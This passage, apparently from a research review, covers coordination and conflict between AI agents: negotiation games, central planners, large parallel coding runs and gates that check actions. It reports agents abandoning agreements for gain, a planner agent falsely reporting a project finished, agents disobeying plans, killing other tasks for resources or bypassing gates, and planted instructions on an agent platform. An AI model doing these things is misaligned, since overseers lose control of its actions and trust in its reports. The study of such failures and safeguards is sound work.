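| Light | Light | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Heavy | Light | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Light | Heavy | 0 | 7 | 7 |
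| Heavy | Heavy | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If both agents work for one company and care only about the total, the best result is 7, with one job heavy and the other light. If they choose separately, both may run heavy, which gives a total of only 2. But if A announces its mode first, B can choose the other one, and the total is 7 whichever mode A picks. Hammond and colleagues point out that an announcement is enough in such cases because A has no reason to lie and B has no reason to choose differently.

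Suppose the agents work for different companies and each counts only its own batches. If A knows B will run light, it can finish 7 batches by running heavy or 3 by running light. If A knows B will run heavy, it can finish 1 by running heavy or none by running light. A does better by running heavy whatever B plans, and the same is true of B. Both therefore run heavy and finish one batch each, although they would have finished three each by both running light. Promises don't help, because A gains by promising to run light and then running heavy. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

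Only the last row counts as conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense, because their definition covers waste but not unfairness. If A finishes seven batches and B none, B's owner can reasonably complain, but B could not do better without A doing worse. By the same standard, two agents that keep resizing a server for different owners are in conflict if the constant changes hurt both, but not if one stops and the server stays at the size the other set.

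The companies could avoid the dilemma if the server blocked two heavy jobs from running at once, or if a contract made heavy use expensive. If the agents share the server every night, they could also take turns in heavy mode. Each would average 3.5 batches, slightly more than if both always ran light, but each would have to trust the other to run light on alternate nights.

Language models often fail to sustain this kind of restraint. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a simulation in which models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested in 2024 kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating, but conflict may get worse because more capable agents are better at pursuing their own side's interests. The CooperBench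 results with newer models suggest that miscoordination won't disappear quickly.

### Where joint plans break down

*When Plans Collide*, a 2026 paper on negotiation between pairs of agents, splits joint planning into three stages: learning what the partner needs, agreeing on a plan, and carrying it out. The agents fail at all three, disclosing too little, settling on early proposals made without enough information, and abandoning agreements when it is time to act.

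Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, measured similar failures in a very similar game. In each of the game's four rounds, two agents buy from a common supply, such as 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold. Each agent has three private projects that need different mixes of materials and earn different rewards. Each can send up to five messages before both place their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any material, the round is an overdraw and neither agent gets a reward.

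The researchers ran 720 games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, paired with each other and with copies of themselves. They used only scenarios that each model could solve alone when it had all the information. They varied how much the goals clashed, measured as the best joint reward divided by the sum of what each agent could earn with the whole supply to itself. A ratio of 1.0 means both agents can have everything they want, while 0.5 means they can earn no more together than either could have earned alone. The table averages the results over the six pairings.

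| Compatibility of goals | Rounds with an overdraw | Rounds with the best joint result | Share of the best joint reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.7% | 31% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 15.3% | 55% | 78% |
| 1.0 | 6.9% | 71% | 89% |

The failures at 1.0 are essentially miscoordination, since neither agent has to give anything up. Overdraws were more than three times as common at 0.5 as at 1.0. The lower rate of best joint results is harder to interpret, because each agent was instructed to maximise its own reward. An agent that refuses a small share of a large total may be doing what its owner wants, whereas an overdraw is bad for both sides.

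Messages helped even when goals clashed. At 0.5, pairs of the same model overdrew in about 78% of rounds without messages and 30% with them. The payoffs probably explain why messages help more here than in the server example, where an agent gains by running heavy even if it expects its partner to do the same. In this game, an agent that is sure its partner will take all the gold gains nothing by ordering gold too, so it has a reason to act on its partner's message.

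Yao and colleagues' other figures fit the three stages fairly well:

- **Learning what the partner needs.** Agents volunteered information about their projects in 55.7% of rounds. The rate understates what they knew, because partners who kept the same projects didn't need to repeat themselves.
- **Agreeing on a plan.** Agents made explicit proposals about what the other should take in 12.9% of rounds, usually in the first message, before they had learned anything. In the first round of games with fixed projects, partners followed 20.4% of these proposals exactly, and about two in five of those led to a result that could have been better. Pairs also got stuck. After a round that avoided an overdraw but left room for improvement, they repeated the same orders 29.2% of the time.
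- **Carrying it out.** Agents abandoned an agreement in 17.1% of all rounds and 41.7% of the rounds with an overdraw. A language model assigned these labels and the ones for disclosure, and its agreement with human annotators was only moderate, so the percentages are approximate.

To find out how many of the failures came from the first stage, the researchers gave GPT-5 mini and Qwen full details of each other's projects before they started talking. Overdraws fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, and the agents almost never misunderstood each other's needs. But they reached the best joint result no more often than before (50.0% against 52.9%), and they abandoned agreements about as often (13.8% against 14.8%). They also became twice as likely to stick with a plan that could have been better. In this pair, the remaining failures were mostly in agreeing on a plan and carrying it out.

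Some agents abandoned an agreement because they worked out their order from scratch and ignored the split they had proposed. Others proposed a plan, got their partner's consent, and then noticed an order that would give them a higher payoff. Repeating the agreement in the context just before the order might help agents that have lost track of it, but agents that have found a better option need an agreement they can't break.

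Agents rarely took turns at getting the larger reward. In games with fixed projects, the higher earner changed between consecutive rounds 16.3% of the time, and the agents alternated in all four rounds in only 2.2% of cases. In some of these games the agents' goals were fully compatible, so they didn't need to alternate, but alternating would have been an obvious compromise in the others.

When goals clashed most, pairs of different models did at least as well as pairs of the same model. Claude and GPT-5 mini together earned 79.8% of the best joint reward, while GPT-5 mini earned 68.2% when paired with a copy of itself and Claude earned 63.7% when paired with a copy of itself. Agents from different companies therefore don't necessarily negotiate badly, even though the rate of textual conflicts on GitHub is higher between different products.

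*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) also found that understanding the other side isn't enough. In one negotiation over the terms of a sale, the buyer agent offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller agent offered accessories and asked to return the allowance to $5,000. Each proposal made sense alone, but the seller's took back what the buyer was trying to gain. When the seller had extra information about the buyer, it formed fairly accurate beliefs, yet the buyer gained and the seller did not.

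Full disclosure may not be possible when agents have different owners. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) proposes a way to settle disputes between agents on a power grid, and it allows for agents that keep their objectives confidential.

### Different goals inside one company

Agents can have different goals even if one company runs them all. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, gives an illustrative case of an inventory agent and a cash-flow agent that counter each other's moves. The inventory agent might order extra stock to avoid running out, for instance, and the cash-flow agent might cancel the order to save money. Somebody in the company has to decide how much a reserve of stock is worth and change the agents' instructions to match,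 because better communication between the agents wouldn't settle the conflict.

This case is a scenario, and the other evidence here on clashing goals comes from games and simulations. None of it documents deployed agents repeatedly undoing each other's work because their owners gave them incompatible instructions, so it can't show how often that happens. The coding agents that Mediratta and colleagues studied worked for different developers, but one program could have satisfied both.

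The opportunities for such clashes seem to be growing. The Gradient Institute consulted industry representatives from Australia and elsewhere for a second report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). It found that organisations rarely connected agents on purpose, apart from coding agents that start their own helpers. But agents working for different employees may already interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

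### Who can impose a rule?

The 2026 report sorts systems by how much governance the agents share, which determines who can intervene when they clash. Sharing governance is separate from sharing goals. Banks that pool their fraud detection have much the same goal despite having different owners, while the inventory and cash-flow agents belong to one owner and have different goals.

| Setting | Who sets the rules | Some of the available checks |
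|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The organisation, for every agent | Fixed message formats; checking the final result against the original task; returning to an earlier state |
| Federation | The members by agreement, or a platform they all join | Shared definitions; joint tests; enforced quotas; waiting periods before a deal becomes final |
| Open environment | No central authority | Containing and verifying every interaction; standards that participants adopt voluntarily |

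If one company owned both agents on the invoice server, it could limit each agent's memory. In a federation, neither company can reconfigure the other's agent, so the limit has to come from their agreement or from whoever operates the server. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint won't work, because an organisation that tells its agents to use less of a shared resource will lose out to those that don't. They suggest quotas or prices that the shared system enforces, with automatic slowdowns if total use gets too high.

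Federations also make ordinary miscoordination harder to prevent. Two companies' agents may exchange a form with a "deadline" field that each interprets differently, so the companies need common definitions as well as a common format. Neither company can inspect the other's agent, and each keeps its own logs, so it is hard to work out afterwards what went wrong.

Mistakes are also harder to reverse. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical buyer that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during the negotiations. The agent checked its limit only once, at the start, so it relies on a stale read and agrees to a price above the new limit. Within one company, somebody could probably cancel the order. Here, the seller may already have set the goods aside, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. Checking the limit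 again before committing would have prevented the problem, and a cooling-off period would have given the buyer time to withdraw.

In open environments, agents deal with strangers, and no shared agreement binds them. An agent can't safely assume that another agent's announced plan is honest. The message may also contain planted instructions, which an agent reading it to coordinate may end up following. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents in posts on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents.

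If a company builds a service agent for human customers and some of them send their own agents instead, its system will include agents it doesn't control, even if it never planned for this. Customers who log in and accept binding terms can form a federation with the company, as long as they keep to those terms. With anonymous visitors, the company can restrict only what its own agent accepts and does.

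## Can a central planner catch conflicts before the agents start?

A company that runs all the agents itself can use centralised plan verification, in which one planner or checker examines every agent's plan for conflicts before work starts, instead of leaving the agents to divide up the work. The planner may be a language model or an ordinary program. The check is easy once someone has listed what each task will read and write, but often nobody can write a complete list until the work is under way.

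### Checking four tasks

Suppose an online shop has four tasks for its agents.

| Task | Writes | Reads |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Return prices in cents instead of dollars | `prices.py` | nothing else |
| 2. Add up a basket | `checkout.py` | `prices.py` |
| 3. Print an invoice | `invoice.py` | `prices.py` |
| 4. Correct the help page | `help.md` | nothing else |

The planner draws an arrow from one task to another wherever the first writes something that the second reads. Here the arrows run from task 1 to tasks 2 and 3. The tasks and arrows form a dependency graph. No arrow points to task 1 or task 4, so both can start immediately. When task 1 is finished, the planner removes it and its arrows, and tasks 2 and 3 can then run in parallel. If every task takes 10 minutes, the job takes 20 minutes instead of 40.

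Two tasks that write the same file also can't run together. If task 4 also had to correct a comment in `prices.py`, the planner would schedule tasks 1 and 4 one after the other, in either order, and the job would take 30 minutes.

If the arrows form a loop, none of the tasks in it can start. Suppose the new `prices.py` needs a currency setting that task 2 will add to `checkout.py`. Task 1 then has to wait for task 2, while task 2 waits for task 1. The planner should reject this plan and ask for the work to be divided differently. One agent could do both tasks, or a new task could first put the currency setting in its own file.

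The canary case also produces a loop, because each agent writes something the other reads. But neither agent needs the other's result, so the planner could run them one after the other. The planner would have prevented the conflict, provided somebody had listed "all deployments" among the things the repairing agent reads.

### Planning ahead or warning afterwards

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) compares three setups on a benchmark called NP-Bench. Agents either work without coordination, receive a warning when another agent touches a file that matters to them, or get instructions from a planner before they start. The planner tells them which files to leave alone and which changes to expect, and sets the order in which their branches merge.

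Muku's planner differs from the method above in two ways. It prevents tasks from running at the same time only if they write the same file, so a task can run alongside one it depends on, as long as its agent knows what change is coming. It also breaks dependency loops by dropping one of the dependencies, so a task may merge before one it relies on.

In nine scenarios with scripted agents, the merged code worked in one without coordination, four with warnings and all nine with a plan. The agents were scripted to avoid a conflict whenever a warning arrived in time or the planner reassigned them. The results therefore show that the planner found the conflicts, but not that real agents would follow its instructions.

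Planning worked better than warnings when the agents worked at the same time and the warning came too late. When one task came after another, warnings did as well as planning, because the second agent hadn't yet made its edit when it was warned. When the tasks were unrelated, all three arrangements succeeded.

Muku then used real agents. One changed an invoice field from `amount`, in dollars, to `amountCents`, in whole cents. Another, whose own copy of the project still had the old format, wrote code to calculate a total. The two changes merge cleanly, but the total is wrong unless the second agent adapts to the new format. The table shows how often the merged code worked.

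| Model | No coordination | Warning | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The difference is large, but the agents with a plan also had more information. The agents with a warning knew only that a teammate might be editing the file, while those with a plan had an exact description of the new field. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, draw on earlier work to caution that a planner may outperform the alternatives because it has extra information, not because it coordinates better. In STALE, an accurate description of the other change was usually enough to make the merged code work, without any schedule. Muku acknowledges the problem and proposes testing a warning that is detailed but late.

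Muku also wrote the lists of files and dependencies by hand, so the test covers only what a planner can do with accurate lists, not whether it could have produced them.

### A manager and separate workspaces

In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) tested a planner that has to work out the dependencies itself. In their system, CAID, a manager agent explores the project, builds a dependency graph and gives tasks to several engineer agents. A task becomes available only when the main branch contains everything the task depends on. The manager assigns files with strong or circular dependencies to the same engineer.

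Each engineer works in a Git worktree, a separate working copy of the project, and tests its changes before submitting them. The manager then tries to merge the changes into the main branch. If Git reports a conflict, the engineer that submitted the change has to fetch the latest version and resolve the conflict. After each merge, the manager updates its plan and assigns more work.

The researchers used two benchmarks. In Commit0-Lite, agents write 16 Python libraries, each from a skeleton and a set of tests. In PaperBench, they write code to reproduce research papers, and a language model grades the code. The table gives the scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

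| Benchmark | One agent | Manager, shared workspace | Manager, separate workspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Commit0-Lite | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

Yang and colleagues cite the PaperBench figures as evidence that concurrency mechanisms matter. The figures support isolation but are weaker evidence about planning, because the agents in the shared workspace also had a manager, which assigned them separate files and warned them not to interfere with each other. With this planning but no isolation, the agents scored 3 percentage points higher than a single agent on Commit0-Lite but slightly lower on PaperBench. Geng and Neubig suggest that the results differ because a manager can read the dependencies from a Commit0 project's existing files and imports, but in PaperBench it has to infer a structure from the paper.

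CAID cost about twice as much as a single agent on PaperBench and took 15% longer. On Commit0-Lite, it cost more than four times as much and took more than twice as long, partly because its engineers work in parallel but their changes merge one at a time. A single agent couldn't have matched CAID's scores just by working longer, since doubling its step limit made little difference and sometimes lowered its score.

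CAID's results also depend heavily on the manager's plan. In one run on minitorch, a small machine-learning library, the manager never assigned anyone to `autodiff.py`, a file that much of the library relies on, and the result passed 8.7% of the tests. In another run, the manager did assign the file, and the result passed 34.3%. A single agent with no manager passed 17.4%, more than the run that left the file unassigned.

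More engineers made planning harder. On simpy, a library for simulations, four engineers worked on separate files and passed 92.1% of the tests. With eight, the manager gave several of them different functions in the same file, `events.py`, and the pass rate fell to 44.3%. These are individual runs, but the average across Commit0-Lite also fell with eight engineers, after rising from two to four.

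*CodeR* (2024) describes a system for fixing reported bugs whose agents follow an explicit plan, a graph that specifies which agent starts, what each agent does, and who receives a summary of the work next. Yang and colleagues report that the system fixed 22% of the bugs with the graph and 10% without it. But the agents work on each bug one after another, so the comparison has little bearing on agents that work at the same time.

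### How finely to divide the work

A plan can be free of conflicts and still divide the work badly. If closely related files go to different agents, the agents have to keep explaining their code to each other. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, give each possible division P a score, where lower is better:

T(P) = W(P) + α C(P)

W is the time taken by the longest chain of tasks that must run in sequence. C is the sum of the dependencies between agents, weighted by how much explanation each requires. The constant α converts C into the same units as W.

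In the shop example, task 4 can have its own agent and doesn't affect the score. The table compares three ways to divide the other tasks when each dependency between agents adds three minutes and when it adds twelve.

| Division | Longest chain | Crossings | Score at 3 minutes | Score at 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents | 20 | 2 | 26 | 44 |
| Tasks 1 and 2 together, task 3 apart | 20 | 1 | 23 | 32 |
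| One agent | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Two agents are best when explanations take little effort, but if they take a lot, one agent should do all three tasks, even though tasks 2 and 3 could run in parallel.

The researchers built this idea into a system called Co-Coder. A language model first outlines the project, listing what each file will define and import. Co-Coder then gives each very widely used file its own agent and groups together the top-level files that connect the rest of the project. A clustering algorithm groups the remaining files so that those in the same group depend mostly on each other. An agent can start on a file as soon as the files it depends on are finished.

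They compared Co-Coder with three other arrangements. All started from the same kind of outline and used GPT-5 mini. These are the averages for 18 projects from CodeProjectEval, a benchmark of open-source libraries.

| Arrangement | Tests passed | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 20.1% | 46 | $1.03 |
| One agent per file | 23.3% | 30 | $1.65 |
| Claude Code agent team | 16.3% | 11 | $0.38 |
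| Co-Coder | 34.1% | 22 | $0.67 |

Every arrangement had an outline, so extra information is a less likely explanation for the gain here than in NP-Bench. The agents with one file each could also talk to each other, but they often wrote code that didn't fit together and had to redo it. Co-Coder has another advantage, though, because it runs the tests at the end and sends each failure back to the agent responsible, so the plan may not account for the whole gain. The result for Claude Code is weak evidence of its usual performance, because it was running on another company's small model.

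Co-Coder's gains tended to be larger in projects with more dependencies per file. But if nearly every file depends on every other, Co-Coder puts them all in one group and the work becomes sequential.

Imports also reveal only some dependencies. In the price example from STALE, if the cache and the bulk update were in separate files, neither file would need to import the other, so a planner would have no reason to keep the two changes apart. The rule that the two changes break doesn't exist until the first agent writes the cache.

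### Large runs in practice

Some of the largest runs have had no central planner. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents at Anthropic that wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. An agent claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

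This worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could pick a different one. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, they all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one.

Carlini solved this by changing the test. GCC, an established compiler, compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler handled only the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to be in that smaller set, so the agents could work on different bugs in different files. Even then, some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and Carlini found these only by further testing. The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines, could build Linux, and cost just under $20,000 to produce.

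Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, changed its approach to planning several times while its agents built a web browser. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin recounts that the project started with a single agent, which wrote a detailed plan but soon lost track of what it was doing. Lin then had the agent draw up a dependency graph of the major work. This let several agents work in parallel, but the results were hardly better because the agents couldn't talk to each other or report problems with the project as a whole.

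Cursor next let the agents choose their own tasks through a shared file. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that, with nobody in charge, the agents avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. The company then brought back a planner, which wrote a complete plan for another agent to carry out with a team of workers. This solved many of the coordination problems, but the slowest worker delayed everyone, and agents that had gone in the wrong direction couldn't change course until the next cycle.

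In the next version, one agent did the planning, supervised the workers and merged their code. It began to stop at random, create too few tasks, and report that the project was finished when it wasn't. Lin concludes that it had too many jobs at once.

Cursor's final design spreads the planning over many agents. A main planner gives parts of the project to subplanners, which can divide them further. Workers complete the tasks in their own copies of the code and report any problems or departures from the plan, so the planners can keep revising it. Cursor removed an agent that had checked and merged all the work, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. It also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors, because one typo could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once.

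Having several planners created another source of conflict. Cursor later had its agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its manual. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares the older system with a redesigned one. In the older system, some planners didn't know about each other and built the same part twice. Others did know about each other and kept reversing each other's changes. The redesigned system requires planners to make sure no two of them decide the same question, and to record their decisions in shared documents. A neutral agent resolves merge conflicts, and another splits up files that grow too large.

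With Grok 4.5, the old system accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor stopped it at around two hours. The new one had fewer than 1,000 in four hours, but much of this drop came from the new system making fewer changes. The old system made 68,000 commits (saved sets of changes) in two hours, about 70 times the new one's pace, so it had roughly one conflict per commit. If the new system kept up its pace, it made about 2,000 commits in four hours, or at most about one conflict for every two commits. That is still a clear improvement, and the new system also passed more of the tests. But Cursor changed many things together, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from better planning.

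Planning should have been easier for the rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, because the agents were translating an existing program from Zig to Rust. Bun's creator and others on the team work at Anthropic, and Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, discloses that much of the work used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes four worktrees with 16 agents in each. They translated 535,496 lines in about two days, and each commit went through two reviews. Afterwards nothing compiled, and fixing about 1,600 errors took another 12 hours or so. The agents had instructions not to run slow commands, including Rust's build tool, so many of these errors may have been ordinary mistakes they had no chance to notice.

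### Keeping agents to the plan

Checking a plan doesn't make agents follow it. In one of the NP-Bench tests, Muku told agents to leave a particular file alone, and none of the five edited it. With so few runs, agents could still disobey as much as 43% of the time. Agents in the study by Oota and colleagues often departed from their own plans, although following ten steps in order is much harder than leaving one file alone.

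Separate workspaces don't enforce a plan either. An engineer in CAID can edit any file in its own copy, including files the manager told it not to change. Unless the unplanned edit causes a textual conflict, it merges without warning.

Cursor allows some departures from the plan, because its agents had become too reluctant to change important code that needed changing. An agent may now make a focused change outside its own task if it leaves a comment explaining why. Any code that relied on the old design then fails to compile, and the agents working on that code find the comment and adapt. This depends on a compiler catching the problem, so it wouldn't have helped with the renamed function in Python. For changes that no compiler can check, such as edits to a database or a live cluster, software would have to compare each write with the plan before allowing it.

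## How does gating an action before it runs work, and what does it cost?

In gated execution, an agent makes its tool calls as usual, but software checks each call before running it and refuses any change to shared state that fails the check. If a planner tells an agent to leave a file alone and the agent tries to edit it anyway, a gate can stop the edit. Maxim Nikolaev of Vladivostok State University designed *Claim Plane*, a gate for coding agents, and published the design in July 2026. A language model may write the declarations that this gate relies on, but an ordinary program makes every decision.

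### What an agent declares

Before an agent starts, the agent or a planner submits a change intent, a structured record of what the agent expects to do. The intent identifies the task, the agent responsible and the exact version of the code that the plan is based on. It lists operations, each pairing a type of access (read, write, extend, delete or rename) with a target, such as a file, a range of lines or a function. It also records what the work depends on, what must stay unchanged and which tests the result has to pass. It includes a lease, a permission that lapses unless the agent renews it.

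Every write in the intent is either committed or contingent. A committed write is one the agent plans to make, and it reserves its target immediately. A contingent write is one the agent may need, and it reserves nothing until the agent attempts it. Without this distinction, the planner would have to declare every possible write to keep the gate from stopping the agent when it needed another file, and agents would then block each other over files they never touched.

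The gate compares a new intent I with the set Γ of intents already active:

Admit(I | Γ) ⇔ SafePair(I, J) for every J in Γ, and the dependencies in Γ ∪ {I} form no loop

SafePair holds if two intents don't overlap or if the software can manage the overlap. For example, two agents may edit separate ranges of lines in one file as long as each stays within its own range. An agent may also rely on code that another is changing, because the software records the dependency. If that code changes, the software marks the first agent's work, and anything built on it, as stale until the agent updates it. When the software can't manage an overlap, the agents have to work one after the other, or the agent that arrived later has to replan.

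### Following one agent through the gate

Once an intent is active, the gate applies this rule to each attempted write m, where O<sub>c</sub> is the agent's committed operations and O<sub>a</sub> its contingent ones:

execute(m) only if Covers(O<sub>c</sub>, m), or Promotable(O<sub>a</sub>, m) and Admit(Promote(I, m) | Γ)

A committed write runs immediately, but a contingent write runs only if the gate can first promote it to a committed write without causing a conflict.

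Suppose agent A is adding a discount to the online shop. It has a committed write to lines 20–60 of `checkout.py` and a contingent write to `prices.py`. Agent B has a committed write to lines 1–30 of `prices.py`.

| A tries to change | A's declaration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `checkout.py`, line 35 | committed | runs |
| `prices.py`, lines 80–90 | contingent | runs after promotion |
| `prices.py`, line 12 | contingent | refused, because B has reserved it |
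| `checkout.py`, line 64 | none | refused |

To promote the write to lines 80–90, the gate drafts a new version of A's intent that commits only those lines of `prices.py`. It then repeats the admission check against the currently active intents. The draft passes, so it replaces the old version and the edit runs. The check fails for line 12, so A's intent stays as it was.

The gate blocks A's edit to line 64 because A's reservation ends at line 60. The gate doesn't check for clashes, so it makes no difference that no other agent needs that line. Nikolaev doesn't let the gate extend a reservation to cover a near miss, since that would quietly change what the agent has permission to do. Line numbers shift as A edits the file, so the software converts them back to the original numbering before comparing them.

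### What the safety argument assumes

Nikolaev argues that no write can take effect outside the agent's current committed operations. The argument depends mainly on every write passing through the gate. An agent that can run commands on the machine might edit a file directly, so the strictest version of Claim Plane uses Linux features to confine the agent. The software also records the project's state after each admitted write. If an agent directly edits a file that Git tracks, the software finds an unexplained difference and refuses the next write or the merge. Detecting an action after it happens is often good enough for code, but not for an email, because it can't be unsent.

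Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that the gates built into five widely used agent frameworks did not hold back other actions running alongside one that was waiting for a person's approval.

The argument also holds only if the gate checks and records an intent in one indivisible step. Otherwise two agents could both find line 12 free and both reserve it, as the two hospital agents both counted two doctors. An agent whose lease has lapsed must not be able to write, even if it is still running. The software therefore gives each new writer a higher number than the last and rejects requests with a lower one. Finally, the check before merging has to examine the files the agents actually produced.

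Even if all this holds, the gate guarantees only that agents had permission for their writes, not that the result works. Like a planner, it would allow both changes in the price example from STALE unless an intent included the rule about clearing the cache.

### Six pairs, then thirty

Nikolaev first tried the gate on six pairs of tasks from CooperBench, three that the benchmark labels as conflicting and three as clean. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the intents and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the code. The strict gate treated every declared write as committed, while the flexible gate kept contingent writes separate. A pair passed only if both features worked in the combined program.

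| Arrangement | Pairs that passed | Pairs run one agent after the other |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel, no gate | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| Strict gate | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| Flexible gate | 3 of 6 | 3 |
| Serial, no gate | 4 of 6 | 6 |

These results aren't enough to rank the arrangements, as Nikolaev acknowledges. Each pair ran once per arrangement, with a single random seed, and agents often write different code on a second attempt. The strict gate and ordinary serial work both ran every pair in sequence, so most of the difference between six and four is probably luck. Even the largest difference, between the strict gate and parallel work, is weak evidence. Their results differed on four pairs, and the strict gate did better on all four. That would happen one time in 16 if each of those pairs were equally likely to go either way.

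The larger *Claim Plane* study followed in August 2026. It used 30 pairs and three seeds, for a total of 90 runs per arrangement, half of them on conflicting pairs.

| Arrangement | All runs passed | Conflicting pairs | Clean pairs | Run one after the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, no gate | 21 of 90 | 3 of 45 | 18 of 45 | 0 of 90 |
| Strict gate | 45 of 90 | 27 of 45 | 18 of 45 | 87 of 90 |
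| Flexible gate | 20 of 90 | 15 of 45 | 5 of 45 | 36 of 90 |
| Serial, no gate | 45 of 90 | 27 of 45 | 18 of 45 | 90 of 90 |

The strict gate's lead over serial work disappeared. The gate beat parallel work by 26.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.6 to 60.0), though the interval is wide because the 30 pairs come from only seven underlying tasks. It did this by making the agents take turns in all but three runs, so a project could have got the same result by telling its agents to work one at a time. The agents took turns even in 42 of the 45 runs on clean pairs, where turn-taking made no difference to the pass rate.

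The flexible gate distinguished better between clean and conflicting pairs, but it stopped 46 of the 90 runs because an agent attempted an undeclared write. In 45 of those runs, the agent had declared other parts of the same file, and in 15 it missed a declared range by ten lines or fewer. In 16 of the stopped runs, the agents were already working one after the other, so there was no simultaneous edit to prevent. The gate never refused a promotion because of a clash with the other agent. It also let 15 of the 45 runs on conflicting pairs proceed in parallel.

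Nikolaev proposes letting the agent amend its intent when it discovers more work, with a new admission check before it continues. That would help with the near misses, but someone still has to predict most of the writes. The agents in both tests also started with pointers to the places that the correct solutions change, so declarations made without such pointers would probably be less accurate.

### Judging actions one at a time

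Blocking an agent's unsafe actions doesn't ensure that it finds a safe way to complete its task. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) highlight a case in which 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, but agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely in most settings. They warn that the finding comes from a single study and needs replication.

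That study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), used τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and shop customers under written rules. A language model reviewed each proposed action before it ran. The 94% applies to one small model, GPT-OSS-20B, on the shop tasks, and is a percentage of proposed actions rather than of tasks.

The gate didn't cause the low rate of safe success. Without a checker, GPT-OSS-20B completed no tasks safely in either setting, and with one it completed at most 0.7% safely. The survey suggests that agents found other unsafe routes, but Sah and colleagues place more emphasis on agents getting stuck. After nearly 85% of interventions, the agent found no safe alternative and either repeated itself or stalled.

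A gate that checks each action separately can also miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) tested this with 500 financial transfers, each valid on its own. A gate with no memory approved all 500, while one that took earlier requests into account let only two run without further approval. The canary case is similar, because each step looked reasonable by itself. To catch this, a gate would need a record of what each agent had read, or a rule that the canary must match `geo`.

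Other studies had better results with gates that check single actions. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, used four fixed rules that looked up the current database record before each write. On a later version of the airline tasks, the rules raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs gave nearly the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this test was not repeated. In these tests, the blocked write was often one that would have made the task fail, such as cancelling a booking that the rules protected. The agent then had another chance to get it right.

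It also helps if the gate gives the agent another way to finish its job. In *LeaseGuard*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that need a resource another task is already using, such as a network port or a file. An agent with enough privileges can finish its own job by shutting the other task down. LeaseGuard records which task holds each resource and whether that task is still healthy. If an action would harm that task, the gate limits the action, suggests an alternative such as a different port, or makes the agent wait. The table combines the results for two models on 60 constructed cases.

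| Arrangement | Existing task survived | New task finished | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 12.5% | 98.3% | 10.8% |
| Instruction to protect existing tasks | 26.7% | 95.0% | 21.7% |
| Ban on destructive operations | 100% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Lock with no record of ownership | 12.5% | 98.3% | 10.8% |
| LeaseGuard | 100% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

The lock made no difference because it controlled only the order in which the gate considered requests, so an agent whose turn came could still shut down the other task. The ban protected every existing task but stopped most of the new ones. LeaseGuard's alternatives account for much of its advantage over the ban, since agents tried an alternative in 81 cases and finished the job in 73. However, these agents had an easier task than the τ-bench agents because they chose from a short list instead of working out a new approach. Both models were also very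 small. Under LeaseGuard, another agent can still displace a healthy task that fails to renew its lease in time.

### Choosing the action together

*CoAct*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, requires the agents to decide as a group on every action that changes shared state before it runs. Each agent can still search, read and calculate independently, and posts short notes on what matters to a shared memory.

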